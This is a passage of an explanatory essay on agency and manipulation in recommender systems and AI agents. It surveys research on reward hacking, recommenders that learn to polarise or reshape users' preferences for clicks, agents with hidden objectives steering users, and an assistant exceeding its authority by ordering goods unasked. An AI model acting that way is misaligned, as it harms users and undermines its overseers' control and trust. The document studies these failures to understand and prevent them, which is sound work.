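# Inconsistency and Manipulation in Increasingly Agentic Recommender and AI Agent Systems

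## What makes a system more agentic, and when does its influence become manipulation?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as posts in a social media feed, the next video, or products on a shop's front page. It usually predicts how the user will respond to each item and puts the items they are most likely to click, view or buy at the top. An AI agent is a newer kind of product built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a payment form, and the agent works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Some developers combine the two into agentic recommenders, which have memory and tools and can plan, converse or buy for a user.

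Recommenders and AI agents both influence people, and both can depart from their makers' stated purpose. Researchers have asked whether these problems get worse as systems become more agentic, meaning that they pursue goals over longer periods, use means nobody specified, and affect the world more directly. The answer depends a good deal on definitions, since the same system can count as an agent, or as a manipulator, under some definitions but not others.

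### How the systems learn

Engineers choose a number for a recommender to increase, called the reward, instead of writing rules about which video should follow which. Typical rewards are clicks, minutes watched and thumbs-up ratings. A training procedure then adjusts the system to increase the reward. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, takes an action such as showing a video, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward.

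Designers also choose how far ahead the system counts reward, its planning horizon. Write r₁ for the reward from the user's next response, r₂ for the one after that, and so on. A system that plans ahead maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the next response counts, and researchers call the system myopic. With γ at 0.9, a minute of viewing ten responses later still counts for about a third of a minute now, so the system can gain by giving up a click today for a longer session tomorrow. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, describes a recommender of this type, a neural network that picks videos on a platform like YouTube and has watch time as its reward. Such systems are in commercial use. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic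 Systems*, name Meta, YouTube and Spotify among the companies that had already put recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on live products.

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then usually train them further using reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's ratings of their answers. The resulting chat assistant can only write replies, but the same model can serve as an agent once it has tools and permission to use them.

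### Four characteristics of agency

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses examples from the industry to show that the word "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user. Anthropic describes them as systems in which the language model directs its own process and tool use. A program that follows a fixed script to rebook a cancelled flight would arguably meet OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's.

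Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and list four characteristics that they say make a system more agentic, particularly in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

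Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a literature review. A researcher using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, so the researcher no longer decides, and may not be able to decide, which papers are relevant. Agency in this sense differs from autonomy. Chan and colleagues count a factory robot as autonomous but not as an agent. It may run for weeks without an operator, but it only performs a prescribed task on one product in one building.

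The table grades four familiar kinds of product on the four characteristics. Chan and colleagues supply no scale, so the grades are judgements.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks | Low to medium: designers fix the method (predict, then sort) but not the order of posts | Medium: nobody approves the order, but wider effects depend on what the user does | High: one number, clicks | Low: only the next response counts |
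| Recommender that maximises long-term engagement | Medium to high: any sequence of items that raises the total will do | Medium: as for the click feed | High: one number, total engagement | High: early choices can pay off weeks later |
| Chat assistant | High: it takes open-ended requests | Low: the user reads the reply and decides | Medium: reward shaped it in training, but the user sets the goal in use | Low to medium: it plans within a reply, then waits |
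| Shopping agent | High: "find me good boots for under £100" leaves the method open | High if it pays without asking, medium if it asks at checkout | Medium to high: the goal is clear but mostly in words | Medium to high: searching, comparing and ordering form a chain |

The four products cannot be ranked on a single scale of agency. The long-term recommender has the longest horizon but the narrowest set of actions, since it can only choose what to show. The shopping agent can do far more, but its plan may last only ten minutes. If agency makes systems more manipulative, it could do so in quite different ways for these two, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

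The grades also depend on how a company sets up its product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and placed them on a five-level scale of autonomy, from a user who directs everything (level 1) to a user who only observes (level 5). Chat assistants that wait for the user after each turn fell at levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, ranged from 2 to 4, while Perplexity's Comet browser carried on by itself once a user had started it. A single chat window can now both answer questions and act on websites, and users may not foresee which request will lead to an action with real consequences.

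In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead describe agency in terms of autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality, mostly on scales from 0 to 5. They give ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without tools, a 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy and 3 for goal complexity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3, 3 and 4, and the two score the same on generality. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of tools, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that new tools or memory can change the profile of the same underlying model.

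The choice of scheme matters most for recommenders. Crook scores the watch-time recommender on eight dimensions and rates it high on goal-directedness, much like the table above, but only low to moderate on temporal coherence, because it has no lasting memory and is inactive until a user opens the app. Under the definition in Chan and colleagues, the same system plans for the long term, because its training rewards it for doing so. For questions about influence, the training seems the better guide, because a system can learn that a certain opening video leads to longer sessions without remembering any particular session.

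### Does talk of machine agency excuse people?

Some critics reject this vocabulary altogether and call AI agency a myth. They argue that the word "agency" makes a program seem to have come about without human intervention, which hides the people who set its goals and the often exploited workers whose labour makes it possible. Calling a feed an agent, for example, can make the firm that runs it seem uninvolved.

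Chan and colleagues share the worry and draw the opposite conclusion. They use "agency" in a narrow sense, with no claim about consciousness or moral standing, in order to counter the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do. A developer who picks a reward has not picked the strategy that training will find. Responsibility stays with people all the same: the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm, and nobody takes this to mean that the employee was a mere instrument. They add that anyone who thinks machine agency impossible will fail to notice when people hand their own decisions over to machines. (They go on to propose regulation, including a threshold of agency above which some sectors would be off limits.)

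This seems right in principle, but it is less helpful for deciding whom to blame. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents that a customer builds on a software company's platform, using a third company's language model. The platform company cannot anticipate every use, the customer cannot inspect the model, and neither fully controls the result, whereas an employer at least knows whom it hired.

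Crook worries about the reverse mistake, failing to recognise a system as an agent. People recognise agents by cues such as a body, self-propelled motion and persistence over time. A feed has almost none of these, yet it learns, adapts to the user and pursues its objective effectively. Users are therefore less wary of it than they would be of a salesman at the door. Calling a system an "agent" carelessly can excuse the company behind it, but avoiding the word can leave users off guard. Staufer and colleagues use words like "pursue" and "choose" but explain in a footnote that these are shorthand for computation, which seems sensible.

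### Forms of inconsistency

A system is inconsistent when its behaviour departs from its stated goal, meaning what designers, operators or users say it is for. This can happen in at least four ways.

A system's reward can differ from its stated goal. A video service might say that it helps people find things they enjoy, but train its recommender on minutes watched. If someone sits through an irritating video to get the answer its title promised, the system records a success. Reward hacking occurs when a system obtains high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Chan and colleagues cite the standard example, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its reward was the game's score, so it left the course and circled indefinitely, collecting points without finishing the race. They also report evidence that larger models and longer training can bring abrupt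 increases in reward hacking, since more capable systems are better at finding ways to score highly that nobody foresaw.

Behaviour can also vary between runs. A customer might ask a shop's chat assistant whether sale items are refundable and be told yes, then ask again the next morning and be told no. Language models usually choose their words partly at random from likely ones, and a small difference early in an answer can lead to larger differences later.

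Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure, during a task, from the goal the user set. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cheap weekend away. After forty web pages, the agent is comparing spas and breakfast menus, and it returns with a well-reviewed hotel at twice the intended price. Lassiter and Bent treat the opposite quality, consistency across memory, context and intent, as one of five dimensions of being an agent.

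Finally, a system can exceed its authority. For example, a user asks an assistant to compare prices on washing machines, and the assistant orders one. It may have judged correctly what the user wanted, but the user did not ask it to buy anything.

These failures have different causes, and more agency could make some more likely and others less likely. The watch-time recommender may behave the same way on every run and follow its reward exactly, yet still fail to serve its makers' stated purpose. Exceeding authority is mostly a risk for systems that can act, and drift is a risk only for those that work through long tasks. A finding that a system is "inconsistent" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these failures the researchers measured.

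### When influence becomes manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, typically without their awareness. Philosophers still disagree about the details of the definition for humans. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions and finds that they combine four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

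A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise its reward during training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, and arrows showing what affects what. If a path runs from the decision through the user's tastes to the reward, the system has an incentive to control those tastes. This path is easy to trace for the long-term recommender, because today's video affects what the user likes, which affects how much she watches next week. In messier systems, it can be unclear which nodes to draw, or where a person's beliefs end and her preferences begin. A system may also have an incentive for a behaviour but too little data or capacity to discover it. And the diagram can miss manipulation that has another origin, such as a language model imitating manipulative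 passages in the novels it learned from.

Intent is the most contentious of the four. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They use this definition to separate systematic patterns from accidents, without making any claim about minds. One test they review asks whether the system performed the action, had alternatives, and rated the action at least as highly as any of them by its own model of the world. Many systems, including language models, have no such model that an outsider can inspect. Another test, based on behaviour, changes the consequences of the system's actions and checks whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence over the person.

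Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a precondition for manipulation. Someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. But a person can be unaware of many things, such as how the system makes its decisions, how its makers trained it, or that it exists, and it is not obvious which of them matter.

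Not every definition of manipulation includes harm, which on one account means that the person would have been better off on balance if the system had not acted. Making donation the default on organ donor forms raises registrations because people tend to leave the default unchanged, and many would call that beneficial manipulation. Others reply that bypassing someone's deliberation is itself a harm.

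An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how much the choice of axes matters. A recommender that maximises engagement could steer users into a long video series, since people who have already put in several hours tend to keep watching because of the time they have spent. Psychologists call this error the sunk cost fallacy. A user might start a twelve-part series on restoring a boat, get bored at part five, and finish it anyway over three late nights.

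If an incentive is enough for manipulation, the feed manipulated her, because her extra hours raised its reward. But this standard would count nearly every system as manipulative. A tutoring program that orders maths exercises to improve pupils' results also gains from changing what they believe, which it must do to be useful.

If the test also requires intent, the answer depends on how the feed works. A recommender trained on total watch time may have ranked part one highly because of the hours of viewing that tend to follow, in which case it meets the test. A feed that ranks by the next click may have shown the same video for its thumbnail alone, without taking later episodes into account. Systems that learn by trial and error sometimes show items more or less at random to see what happens. If the series reached her that way, the incentive existed but the system chose the video by chance.

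If manipulation must also be covert, the feed's influence counts as manipulation if the user didn't know that it favours series because they keep people watching. It wouldn't count if she had read this on a label beside the first episode and pressed play anyway.

Finally, whether the same videos and three late nights harmed her depends on what she would have done instead and how she feels about them later. If she would have slept, the feed probably harmed her. If she would have watched something equally long on another site, or if she is glad a month later to know how to varnish a hull, it probably did not, and under the strictest definition no manipulation took place.

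Later papers define manipulation in different ways. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. It does not require harm, so the boat series would qualify as long as the watch-time target stays hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists features such as hidden intent, the exploitation of weaknesses and tailoring to an individual, but does not require all of them, which makes manipulation a matter of degree. Crook does not require intent, and calls a system adversarial to its user if it behaves as if it were maximising a measure that rises when users act against their own higher-order goals. These are the goals they choose on reflection, such as health or a career. Crook's test looks the most practical for the boat series, because it can be applied without access to the feed's inner workings and uses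 the user's own goals as the standard. However, applying it requires knowing her considered goals, which can't be learned from a log of clicks.

### Persuasion, deception and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals and offers relevant facts and sound reasons. It succeeds only if those facts and reasons survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion leaves the person's reasoning intact but removes the acceptable alternatives, so giving in becomes rational.

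A shopping agent persuades when it tells the user that one pair of boots is waterproof and another is not, and the user can check. It deceives when it claims that only two pairs are left when there are hundreds. It manipulates without saying anything false when it mentions every product recall by one brand and none by the brand that pays it commission. It comes close to coercion when the user depends on it for the list of options and it hides all but one. Carroll and colleagues make this last point about search engines, which determine the choices their users see.

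Researchers define persuasion and manipulation differently. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for every attempt to change beliefs or behaviour and treat manipulation as a harmful subset of it, whereas Carroll and colleagues treat the two as parallel categories. Both regard deception as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation is hardest to distinguish from persuasion. Graphic smoking warnings, for example, appeal to fear and add no new information, yet few people would call them manipulative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the usual contrast between honest argument and influence without a person's full awareness, and lists distinguishing harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as an open problem. An experiment in which a chatbot changed people's minds has therefore shown persuasion in the broad sense, but whether it has also shown manipulation depends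 on how the chatbot did it.

### By the system, or through it

An operator can use a system to manipulate people, as in a disinformation campaign. Carroll and colleagues focus instead on manipulation by the system itself, which no designer intended and which arises because the training rewards it or the training data contain examples of it. The distinction is clear at the extremes. A company that instructs its chatbot to tell customers falsely that an offer ends tonight is manipulating them through the chatbot. If a recommender learns to exploit the pull of unfinished series and nobody at the company is aware of it, the system itself is manipulating users.

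In some cases, the operator sets the aim and the system chooses the tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that Sabour and colleagues gave conversational agents hidden objectives and found that the agents could steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. *The Hidden Puppet Master* describes the commercial version, in which a system's stated intent is to help or inform but its hidden intent is to sell an upgrade or keep the customer from leaving.

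This middle ground grows with agency, more or less by definition. Underspecification means that people name the goal and leave the method to the system, so the more underspecified a task is, the less an operator needs to know about how the system meets the goal. That ignorance does not excuse the operator. On one account of human manipulation that Carroll and colleagues review, a manipulator need only intend the end and be reckless about the means. A company would seem to fit that description if it rewards watch time, learns that its feed traps people in series they no longer enjoy, and leaves the reward unchanged.

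### Measuring harm and intent

Judging whether a feed harms its users requires comparing it with an alternative, which could be a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. Choosing one already takes a position on what users are entitled to. Comparing users with their earlier selves does not help much, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news feed keeps someone informed. Some researchers try to estimate how preferences would have shifted without the recommender and use that natural course as the baseline. But if users would have become more politically extreme without the recommender, this method would count a feed that makes their views more moderate as causing an unwanted shift.

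Researchers also can't ethically do serious harm to volunteers to prove that a system can cause it. Akbulut and colleagues, who score a model's manipulative cues separately from its effects on people, therefore used mild stand-ins for harm, well short of the "significant harm" in the EU's AI Act.

The main obstacle to testing for intent is access. The tests require seeing the system's inner workings, or at least being free to change its environment and watch it adapt, and the large platforms keep their recommenders secret. When Twitter published parts of its algorithm in 2023, it withheld the trained model weights, which Carroll and colleagues consider the most important part for an audit of manipulation. Companies also have little reason to look hard for manipulation, since a proven case would damage them. Outsiders may therefore almost never be able to apply a definition that includes intent,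 but leaving intent out would mean counting accidents as manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues sort possible studies of manipulation by whether the system and the users are real or simulated. Simulations cost little, harm nobody, and can show that a certain reward favors manipulation and that a system will learn to manipulate. But they assume a model of how people's preferences change, a process nobody understands well. Laboratory studies with real people can measure a change of belief or a choice, but a half-hour session cannot reveal a strategy that takes months. Audits of live platforms are the most realistic, but they face problems with access, law and cost.

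Asking users directly would partly avoid the problem of judging harm. A platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, compare their answers with the time they actually spend, and ask afterwards whether they approve of any change in themselves. Users would then set the standard instead of researchers, although Carroll and colleagues point out that some of the answers would conflict directly with the platform's interests.

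## Why would a recommender that plans ahead learn to change its users?

Every recommender changes its users to some extent, because people develop tastes for things they see often. A recommender that plans ahead may also learn to change them in ways that increase its reward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2019 that a system rewarded for long-term engagement might make people's preferences more predictable instead of catering to the preferences they already have. If users click more often after their preferences change, the system will tend to learn, by trial and error, to make the recommendations that cause the change.

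Researchers have studied this argument with causal diagrams and simulated users. They understand the learning algorithms fairly well but have had to assume how people's preferences change, and their results depend heavily on those assumptions.

### Recommendation as a decision process

Engineers who use reinforcement learning usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out a version that matches common designs for news and social media feeds. It has five parts:

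- The states are the situations in which the system has to choose. For a feed, a state is mostly a record of the user's recent behaviour, such as the number of clicks on each type of content in the past hour and the past day.
- The actions are the items, or bundles of items, that the system can show.
- The transitions give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. After the system shows an article about football, for instance, the record will contain either one more click on football or one more football article that the user ignored.
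- The reward is usually 1 for a click or a like and 0 otherwise.
- The discount rate is γ, as in the earlier formula.

A recommender's policy, which training adjusts, is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

This list does not include the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans show why that matters with the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform and have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records of the two, so it treats them as being in the same state, but Alice is more likely to click on a later article about federal politics. Because something outside the record affects what happens next, Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable to the model to represent the user's interests and opinions.

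They then draw a causal influence diagram. Each recommendation is a square, each state a circle and each reward a diamond, and another circle at each step represents the user's hidden opinions. An arrow leads from each recommendation to the next state, because the user's response goes into the record, and another leads from that state to the reward. Designers want the system to earn reward this way, by showing an article that the user likes and getting a click. But an arrow also leads from the recommendation to the user's opinions at the next step, since reading an article can change someone's mind. Another leads from those opinions to the state after that, since opinions affect clicks. A recommendation can therefore raise later rewards by changing the user's opinions.

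Such a path creates what researchers call an instrumental control incentive. It is instrumental because the reward counts only clicks, and opinions matter only as a way to get them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, state the condition as a comparison. Suppose a feed follows its best policy and shows a user a political article, but her opinions develop as they would have after an article about gardening. If this would change the expected number of clicks, the feed's reward depends on its influence over her opinions, so the feed has the incentive.

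A system can have such an incentive without acting on it. The diagram contains no numbers, so it shows that influencing users' opinions could affect the reward, but not whether changing them would increase the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can change the user's opinions in a way that increases its expected reward. Even then, the system may never discover the strategy. They say a system "exploits" user tampering only if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

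### A ten-step example

An invented example shows when changing the user earns more clicks. A feed can show neutral or partisan items. The user clicks on neutral items with probability 0.5, whatever she has seen before. She clicks on the first partisan item with probability 0.3, and each partisan item she sees raises this by 0.1, up to 0.8. The table compares an all-neutral feed with an all-partisan one.

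| Step | Chance of a click, neutral | Total so far, neutral | Chance of a click, partisan | Total so far, partisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
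| 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 6.5 |

A feed that maximizes only the next click shows neutral items, because their expected clicks are 0.5, compared with 0.3 for partisan items. Over five steps the two policies tie at 2.5 expected clicks, and over ten steps the partisan policy gets 6.5 and the neutral policy 5.0. A feed that shows two partisan items and then returns to neutral ones gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than one that stays neutral, because it gives up clicks to change the user and stops before the change brings in extra clicks. Heavy discounting works much like a short horizon. Over ten steps, the partisan policy does better only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.73.

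If the user's interest in partisan items had stayed at 0.3 whatever she saw, ten of them would have received only 3.0 clicks, and the same training would have taught the recommender to show neutral items. The partisan policy therefore meets the test for exploiting user tampering. The reward has no political term, and the platform's figures would show only that engagement had risen.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a user with two possible sets of preferences and an action that permanently moves her from the original set to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy will change the user when the horizon is long enough. The system gives up reward only once to change her, but the gain recurs at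 every later step.

They illustrate the problem with a user who dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The system breaks even after two steps, and any longer horizon favours showing him conspiracy theories. Engagement data record the user's reaction to each item at the time he sees it. A system that maximises the total therefore counts his clicks as a believer just as much as his earlier distaste, and gives no priority to the judgement he held as a sceptic.

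### Tampering with simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find such a strategy by itself. Their simulated feed makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation represents a user's opinions as three probabilities, one for clicking on each kind of article. A "strong left" user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on each of the other kinds with probability 0.1. A "moderate left" user starts at 0.3 for left-wing, 0.25 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user has 0.4 for centrist articles and 0.2 for each of the other kinds.

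Users in this simulation become more partisan when they see the other side's articles. Each time a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

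The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and updates those estimates through experience. It had access only to the number of articles it had shown from each source and the number the user had clicked. The discount rate was 0.999, so a click at the end of the session counted almost as much as one at the start.

After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the learned policy 10,000 times for each of the five users. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed what kind of user each one was. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the users now clicked more often. For right-wing users, the pattern was reversed. The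 polarisation rule did not affect the centrist user, who got recommendations that matched their initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with four users who had not been part of the training.

By a rough estimate, a recommender can get more clicks from a strong left user by showing her right-wing articles first. If she receives 30 left-wing articles, she will click on about 12. Suppose instead that ten right-wing articles are enough to raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the maximum of 0.75. She will then click on about one of those ten and 15 of the 20 left-wing articles that follow, for a total of about 16.

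The result is less surprising than it may sound, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a polarisation rule that rewarded tampering and deliberately chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges towards the best policy. The algorithm was therefore likely to learn to tamper. Deep Q-learning, which industry prefers for large systems, might have settled on a harmless policy that was merely good. The more informative finding is that the algorithm learned from clicks alone which users it could push and in which direction. It had no access to their opinions and no description of the polarisation rule.

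Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude baseline, which recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. The baseline earned similar rewards. They see this as a further reason for concern, because training converged on tampering each time they repeated it, even though a policy that did not exploit tampering would have done about as well. However, the comparison is imperfect because about a third of the baseline's random recommendations to a left-wing user are right-wing articles, which also polarise her, so some of its reward comes from polarisation too.

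Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), built on this work to study deliberate manipulation. Sparr designed rewards to encourage agents to shift the political beliefs of simulated users. In this case an operator manipulates users through the system, so the system does not have to discover the strategy by chance. Sparr did not claim that anyone was doing this, or even that the user models and algorithms of the time made it possible.

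### How selection can undo short-sighted training

An obvious precaution is to keep the system myopic. In the ten-step example, a myopic feed would not accept a 0.3 chance of a click now instead of a 0.5 chance, however large the later gain. Setting γ to 0 is meant to ensure this, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that it may not be enough.

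Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender can change the mix of people who use it. For example, inflammatory articles can attract users with extreme views and drive moderates away. It can also change what individual users are interested in. Neither change is necessarily bad, and some systems are designed to cause such shifts. A car's collision warning, for instance, is meant to prompt the driver to avoid the collision it predicts.

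Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the ten-step example, the incentive to show partisan items is present, but myopic training hides it.

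The incentive to change users can return through an outer loop, a second process that chooses between learners or adjusts how they learn. Krueger and colleagues mostly used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Suppose a company runs 20 copies of a myopic feed, and one happens to show partisan items because of a quirk in its starting values. After ten steps, it has 6.5 expected clicks and the others have 5.0, so the company replaces a weaker feed with a copy of it. Each feed still learns only from the next click, but the company selects feeds based on all ten steps. A firm that trains on immediate clicks and then picks the version with the best monthly engagement could produce the same effect without realising it.

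Krueger and colleagues built simple tests to detect this. In one, an agent plays a game against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect, because it ignores the next round. Cooperation here represents giving up reward now to change the conditions in which the agent will act later, which the designers wanted to rule out.

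Without an outer loop, agents almost always defected. With one, they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and selection frequent. They did so even when selection followed every step, which a longer horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm also picks up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation, and the algorithm credits the benefit to its present action. Q-learning with γ at 0 and no outer loop made this mistake in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a starting point that the researchers had set up to make it possible.

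The proposed fix, context swapping, moves the learners between parallel copies of the environment, so a learner that works to change one copy leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, though some small populations with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The fix did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. There, seeing an article always increases the user's interest in that type, and users who like what they see come back more often. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made them accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the users were typically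 all of a single type.

The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Among weaker ones, selection was associated with less shift. This fits what Chan and colleagues report about reward hacking in larger models, although the finding comes from one small artificial environment.

Context swapping had little effect on the shift here, probably because the copies of the environment diverged, so a recommender that had learned one population's tastes then had to serve another. Farquhar and colleagues reran the comparison in nearly the same environment, using 100 random starting points, and found that swapping reduced the shift at first but increased it in the end. Swapping slowed learning early on but eventually made the recommenders more accurate. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topic more often, which further strengthens the user's interest in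 it.

### Does myopia protect users?

Researchers had given conflicting advice about how far ahead a recommender should plan. Some recommended myopic systems, others described one-step systems that had an incentive to influence people, and YouTube had explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll, Foote and colleagues try to reconcile these positions and argue that each is partly right.

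The case for myopia is that some kinds of influence take time. A system with a five-step horizon cannot learn a strategy that needs ten steps. Even when a strategy fits within the horizon, there may be too few steps left to make up for the reward it gave up, as with the partisan items at step four.

But a recommender with a short horizon also ignores the clicks it will lose later by influencing its users. Suppose that clickbait has a 0.7 chance of a click and a neutral item 0.5, but every clickbait item the user sees lowers all her later chances of clicking by 0.05, because she trusts the feed less. A myopic feed always chooses clickbait, since its chance of a click is 0.2 higher at every step. Over ten steps it gets 4.75 expected clicks, while neutral items would have gotten 5.0. A feed that plans over all ten steps avoids clickbait until near the end of the session.

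A longer horizon helps in this case because the harm eventually reduces the reward. The disappointed user clicks less or leaves, so a system that counts those future clicks is rewarded for keeping her trust. But a contented conspiracy theorist keeps clicking, so the harm to him doesn't reduce the reward. Planning ahead therefore protects users from influence they come to resent, provided the platform can measure the effects of that resentment, but it also makes the system better at influence they come to like. This seems to be the main reason neither a short nor a long horizon is safe in general.

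Myopic systems can also change users without any incentive to do so. In the ten-step example, suppose the feed happens to show three partisan items. The user will then click on the next one with probability 0.6. Partisan items are now the best choice for a feed that counts only the next click, so it keeps showing them until her interest reaches the limit.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, prove a similar result for a different kind of user. They represent the user's preferences and each item as arrows of equal length, in a space whose dimensions might be genres or themes. The user's affinity for an item is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each item, the user's arrow turns towards it if she liked it and away from it if she disliked it. A system that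 keeps showing one mildly liked item will therefore end up with a user who loves it, even if the system doesn't plan ahead. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the user's affinity rises from 0.1 to about 0.7 after 24 showings and above 0.99 after 50.

Influence can also enter through the training data. To remove the incentive to change users, engineers might reward a feed for the clicks a model predicts from a user's initial opinions, rather than for her actual clicks. But such models are commonly fitted to past clicks from people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. The predictions then depend on how people react to recommended content, and a feed that maximises the predicted clicks adapts to that reaction. *Discovering Agents* (2022) treats this as a form of goal-directed influence.

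A newer proposal, *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, tries to keep some benefits of foresight while training the system myopically. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it has improved future prospects. Training does not pass later rewards back to earlier actions, so the system gains nothing from a long-term strategy unless the overseer approves of its steps. In the ten-step example, the feed would learn to open with a partisan item only if the overseer scored it more than 0.2 higher than a neutral one.

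For recommenders, this would shift much of the difficulty to the overseer. A person who cares about the user's interests might give partisan items low scores, but a platform with millions of users would probably need software to do the scoring. If engineers trained that software on long-term engagement, it would score partisan items highly for the same reason a planning system chooses them.

### Do people change as the models assume?

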